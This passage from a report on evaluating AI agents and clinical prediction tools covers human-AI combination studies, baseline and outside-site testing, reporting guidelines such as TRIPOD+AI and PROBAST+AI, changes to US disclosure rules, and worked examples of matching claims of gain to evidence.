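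These studies show why an evaluator should keep separate results for the tool alone, people alone, and people with the tool, since none can substitute for another. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI, perhaps because they could then tell when to overrule it.

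### Agents that do the work themselves

Trials of agents that do a job in place of a person are still uncommon. In one of the largest, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), a recruitment company randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, one with a voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision.

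Applicants the agent interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer and 18% more likely to start a job. They were also 17% more likely to still be in the job after a month, so the extra offers don't seem to have gone to unsuitable people. This is good evidence that an agent can beat usual practice at one well-defined part of a job, but not that it could make the hiring decisions. The company also may not have needed an agent, since applicants might have given equally useful answers to a fixed list of recorded questions.

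The Taobao experiment, in which chats became shorter but customers became less satisfied, compared people supervising an agent with people working alone. It had no group of eligible chats that the agent had to handle unsupervised, so the company couldn't tell how much difference the supervision made.

A company can find out by randomly dividing requests into three groups. Suppose it sends 1,000 requests to each and gets these results:

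| | Correct outcomes | Staff time per request |
|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 850 | 10 minutes |
| Agent alone | 800 | none |
| Agent, with staff checking | 860 | 8 minutes |

If the company compared only the first and last rows, it would see a slightly better service that saves two minutes per request. The middle row shows that staff spend 8,000 minutes on checking to gain 60 more correct outcomes, or more than two hours for each one. That much time may be well worth spending on a mortgage application but not on a lost password.

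## What to require before a claim of gain is accepted

No rule requires a company to run such a comparison before advertising an agent. Medicine has had standards for studies of predictive tools since 2015, but they mostly cover what researchers report, not which tests they run. A buyer who wants a baseline comparison or an outside test usually has to ask for it.

### What the reporting guidelines ask for

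Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, list 27 items that a study of a clinical prediction model should report, whether the model is a regression or a neural network. Several of them concern baselines or sites:

| Item | What researchers should report | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 3a | Why they did the study, with references to existing models | Baseline |
| 12e | How they measured performance and, if relevant, compared several models | Baseline |
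| 6a | The number and location of the centres that took part | Site |
| 16 and 20c | How the test data differ from the development data | Site |
| 12d and 23b | Whether they examined differences between hospitals, and what they found | Site |

A study can satisfy all of these items without comparing its model to a baseline or testing it at an outside site. For example, researchers could mention the NEWS points score in their introduction, never calculate it for their own patients, and still meet item 3a. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that their checklist covers how to report a study and doesn't prescribe how to evaluate a model.

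Reviews cited by Collins and colleagues found that studies of prediction models often left out key details. *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods*, a 2021 review, found the same problem in cancer research. These reviews cover studies from before TRIPOD+AI, so they don't show whether the new checklist has improved reporting. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline*, an updated tool for scoring how closely a study follows the checklist, came out only in December 2025.

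A complete report can still describe a poor test. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 34 questions for judging a study's quality, 18 of them about how researchers tested the finished model. None is about whether the model beat a simpler one, although the instructions advise readers to name a comparison model before starting. One question is whether researchers tested the model only on the data they used to build it. But a study can earn the best rating, "low risk of bias", without testing the model on outside data if it used a large dataset, tested the model properly on that dataset and had no other serious faults.

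Reviewers would have found the label leakage in the first version of Epic's sepsis model by asking whether researchers determined the outcome without using the model's inputs. They would have missed it if they had asked only whether the inputs were available when the model ran, because the antibiotic orders were already in the record.

A low risk of bias means the reported accuracy is probably close to the truth, not that the model is useful. A careful test of a bad model should still be rated at low risk of bias. PROBAST+AI has a separate rating for whether the patients, inputs and outcome match the reader's intended use, and a hospital can use that rating to mark down a study of patients unlike its own.

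TRIPOD-LLM, from 2025, adapts TRIPOD to language models. DECIDE-AI covers the early clinical use of AI decision support, including its safety and how people work with it. Both are reporting guidelines, so a study can follow them without comparing the AI to a baseline or testing it at an outside site. CONSORT-AI comes closer to ensuring a comparison, but only because it covers randomised trials, which already have a comparison group.

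### US rules on disclosure and review

For about two years, American hospitals had a right to basic facts about the predictive tools in their record software. From January 2025, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme for that software, required developers to disclose 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these covered who built and funded a tool, its intended use, known limits and training data, how the developer validated it and how well it performed. They also included uses for which the tool was unsuitable (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024).

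ONC is now ending this requirement. It had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule of October 2026 removes only 14 and revises seven, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026). It still eliminates these disclosures, often called AI model cards, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). The rule also ends the requirement that developers apply risk management to the tools. Most of the rule takes effect on 27 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026).

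ONC argued that the cards had no demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The California Attorney General (2026) objected, comparing a card to a nutrition label. A doctor treating a patient is unlikely to read 31 facts about an alert, so the cards may well have had little effect on care. But a hospital committee choosing an alert could have used them to see whether anyone had tested it elsewhere. The rule required developers to disclose information but not to test their tools, so one could comply without comparing its tool with a simple score.

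The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews some medical software before sale, but a 2016 law excludes certain decision-support tools from the legal definition of a medical device (FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026)). Among other conditions, an excluded tool must let a clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation (Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026)). Meeting this condition does not show whether the tool is accurate. A doctor may understand why the tool flagged one patient and still not know whether 13% or 30% of its alerts are correct.

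In January 2026, the FDA issued guidance that eases enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment (National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health*, 2026) and for some prediction software (Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness*). The next day, it withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software (Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, 2026).

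Even FDA clearance doesn't show that a tool beats a simple baseline. The Rothman Index was already cleared when it performed only as well as NEWS at Yale New Haven.

### How many hospitals test their models

With few official requirements, much of the testing is left to hospitals. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals, according to the University of Minnesota. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, Healthcare Dive reports.

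The 61% probably counts hospitals that had tested most or all of their models. In ONC's analysis of the same survey, 63% of hospitals with predictive models had tested most or all of them for accuracy, and 80% had tested at least some. By 2024 these shares were 71% and 82%. The improvement therefore came mainly from hospitals that already tested some of their models and began testing more.

These figures may be too favourable. Only about half of the hospitals responded in 2024, and those that did were describing their own testing. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, which uses the same survey, reports that the questions covered local tests of accuracy, local tests of bias and monitoring after launch. They did not cover comparisons with a baseline, so a hospital that had measured an alert's AUROC but never compared the alert with a points score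 would still count as having tested it for accuracy.

Local testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. It should be more common at hospitals that buy models, because they need an outside test more than hospitals that develop their own. Richer hospitals and members of larger systems also tested more. Nong and colleagues suggest that other hospitals may lack money, technical staff or a financial incentive, may underestimate the possible harm, or may think nobody requires a test (Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*).

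### Guidance for agents

Guidance for AI in general is less specific. The best-known American document is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It recommends that organisations show that a system performs well in conditions similar to those where they will use it, and document how far the results might apply beyond the conditions in which it was developed. Testing at an outside site is a good way to do both, but the framework does not require it.

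The NIST framework also tells organisations to consider workable alternatives that don't use AI. This comes closer to requiring a baseline than anything in TRIPOD+AI. But the guidance is meant to reduce risk, and an organisation can consider an alternative without measuring how well it performs.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. It requires developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not the accuracy of a simpler method for comparison.

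AI laboratories decide what to publish, and their reports usually compare a new model with its predecessor and its rivals on public benchmarks. These comparisons help a customer choose between models, but not decide whether the task needs an agent. Some laboratories have taken steps against contamination, but those steps don't add a simple baseline or involve an outside company.

AI laboratories know how to compare a model with a baseline. To find out whether a model could help someone plan a biological attack, Anthropic has compared people who had the model with people who had only the internet. The same design would work for a claim that an agent helps accountants: compare accountants who have the agent with accountants who have only their existing software.

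### The case against strict requirements

Companies have reasonable objections to compulsory testing, starting with cost. Suppose a support agent costs $200,000 a year, a local test costs $20,000, and there is a 30% chance that the agent is no better than the buyer's existing software. A test that reliably detects a useless agent would save an average of $60,000 in first-year fees, three times its cost. If the agent cost only $20,000 a year, the average saving would be $6,000, which is less than the cost of the test.

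Small buyers could share the work of testing. Finding the right answers to 500 old requests takes 50 hours at six minutes each, or five hours per agent if ten developers test their agents on the same set. Several companies could each contribute a set and act as outside test sites for one another's suppliers. They would have to keep the requests private and replace them regularly, or developers would start tuning their agents to them. Testing long conversations would also require a working copy of each company's systems, because old records don't show how a customer would have replied to the agent.

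A shared test doesn't remove the need for some local testing. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital that installs version 2 of Epic's sepsis model to check its performance locally, because the right alert threshold differed so much between the four health systems in their study.

Secrecy is a weaker objection, because a bank can run the finished agent on its own systems and release only the scores. The developer then doesn't have to reveal its prompts, and the bank doesn't have to share its customers' messages, which it can't do anyway. Researchers at Michigan tested Epic's first model in much the same way. The contract can also give the buyer the right to publish such results.

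A more serious problem is that developers replace models faster than researchers can finish studies. MetroHealth's trial of Epic's first sepsis model came out in 2022, the year Epic released the second version, and agents change much faster. But old versions can stay in use for years. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using Epic's first version, according to Wong and colleagues, so the trial was still relevant to them.

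A short test after each update can partly solve this problem. Suppose a company runs the old and new versions of its agent on the same 500 tasks. The new version solves 30 that the old one failed and fails 30 that the old one solved. The scores are equal, with a margin of error of about 3 points, so the new version is unlikely to be more than 3 points worse. If the old version had an 8-point lead over the baseline, the new one probably still has most of it. The test takes days, while repeating a trial with customers would take months. It can't detect everything that matters to customers, so a company should still repeat the full trial after a major redesign.

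Waiting for evidence delays the benefits of a good tool. If an agent saves ten minutes on each of 5,000 requests a month, a three-month delay wastes 2,500 hours of staff time. A company can halve that loss by giving the agent to a random half of its customers during those months, which also produces the evidence. If the agent turns out to be harmful, the other half of the customers avoid the harm.

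The requirements should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. An agent that drafts replies for staff to edit might need only a comparison with a simple baseline at the company that developed it. An agent that issues refunds should also pass tests at other companies and then be monitored. If an agent decides who gets medical treatment, it is reasonable to require a randomised trial.

None of these objections justifies leaving out a baseline. Running a single model call or a scripted workflow on the same tasks needs no outside site, reveals no secrets and rarely takes more than a few days.

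### Matching the claim to the evidence

A developer that can't afford a strong test can make a weaker claim. Suppose a developer has built a support agent and tests it at its own company, its home site. It assigns 1,000 requests at random to the agent and another 1,000 to a scripted workflow, with the same model and spending limit. A request counts as resolved if a reviewer judges the answer correct and the customer doesn't return within a week. The developer then freezes both systems and repeats the test at two other firms:

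| | Agent | Scripted workflow | Gap | Likely range for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 70% | 62% | +8 points | +4 to +12 |
| First outside firm | 66% | 63% | +3 points | −1 to +7 |
| Second outside firm | 58% | 60% | −2 points | −6 to +2 |

These results support some claims and not others:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Verdict for this agent |
|---|---|---|
| It works on our tasks | A success rate on new requests at home, with a clear definition and a checked grader | Supported: 70%, with a likely range of 67% to 73% |
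| It beats a simple alternative on our tasks | A strong baseline, chosen in advance, with the same budget and similar requests | Supported: 8 points better |
| It beats what we do now | A fair comparison with current staff and software | Untested |
| It beats a simple alternative at other sites | The frozen agent and the same baseline at several outside firms | Not supported: one small gain and one small loss |
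| It improves outcomes at our site | A randomised or carefully staggered trial that measures what customers or the company gain | Untested |
| It improves outcomes at new sites | Trials of that kind at several outside firms | Untested |

The developer could truthfully write: "In a test in November 2026, our agent resolved 70% of requests at our own company, compared with 62% for a scripted workflow. Its rate was 3 points higher than the workflow's at a second firm and 2 points lower at a third, and either difference could be due to chance." The developer should not advertise "an agent that resolves 70% of requests", because the agent resolved 58% at one of the outside firms.

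The home result was probably not typical. The average gap at the two outside firms is 0.5 points, give or take 3. The home gap is 7.5 points larger, give or take 5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The developer may have unintentionally tuned the agent to its own customers' requests.

Two outside firms are too few to predict the result at a third, since the formula from the section on outside tests gives a range of 0.5 ± 55 points for a new site. More requests at the first firm would help settle whether the agent is better there, but the result would still apply only to that firm. If the true gap is 3 points, the developer would need about 4,000 requests for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

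Testing at more firms would help more. Suppose the developer tests the agent at six more firms and finds gaps of +5, +2, +6, +4, +7 and +3 points. The average over all eight outside firms is 3.5 points, give or take 2.3. The developer could claim that the agent beats the workflow on average at firms like these. It still couldn't promise a gain to the next customer, because the likely range for a single new firm runs from −3.5 to +10.5 points. Some of that spread is chance variation from testing each system on only 1,000 requests per firm, so larger tests might narrow it.

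The developer might also suspect that the agent did worse at the second firm because that firm's refund rules are unusually complicated. This idea is worth testing, but it doesn't yet justify claiming that the agent works at every firm with simple rules. Almost any two firms differ in some way that could explain a bad result afterwards. The developer should write down which kinds of firms the claim covers, pick new firms that fit, and test whether the agent beats the simple baseline there.

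To claim that the agent improves on current practice, the developer would have to add a third group of requests that staff handle in the usual way. If staff resolve 85% of them, the agent's 8-point lead over the workflow matters only if the agent saves enough time or money to make up for the worse service.

### When a claim expires

A test result applies to a particular version, at a particular place, over a particular period. Some changes should prompt a new test even if nobody has complained:

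| Change | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version | The provider retires the model behind the agent | The short test on saved tasks, for both the agent and the baseline |
| A new group of users | The company starts selling to businesses as well as households | The comparison with the baseline, on the new group's requests |
| A changed workflow | Refunds over $100 now need a manager's approval | The whole process, including the time staff spend on it |
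| A drifting error rate | Reviewers find more wrong answers each month | A review of recent failures, then the comparison with the baseline |

The last change is easy to miss, because no one decides to make it. A company can watch for it by reviewing 200 random requests a month and investigating whenever the agent has resolved fewer than 127. If the agent still resolves 70% of requests, reviewers should find about 140 successes, and the count would fall below 127 only about 2% of the time, causing a false alarm about once every four years. If the true rate fell to 60%, the rule would catch it in the first month about 83% of the time. A smaller fall, to 67% for example, could go unnoticed for many months.

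An agent's success rate can fall because customers are asking harder questions, which would hurt the workflow too. To check whether the agent has lost its advantage, the company can keep sending a small random share of requests to the workflow. At 5% of 5,000 requests a month, the workflow would handle 1,000 in four months, enough to measure the gap to within about 3 points. Where a wrong answer could do serious harm, the company should instead run the workflow without sending its answers to customers, or have staff check them first.

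The baseline can go out of date as well. Suppose a new language model raises the agent's success rate from 70% to 72% and the workflow's from 62% to 69%. The agent's lead has fallen from 8 points to 3. A company that retested only the agent would report an improvement and miss that the cheaper workflow had nearly caught up.
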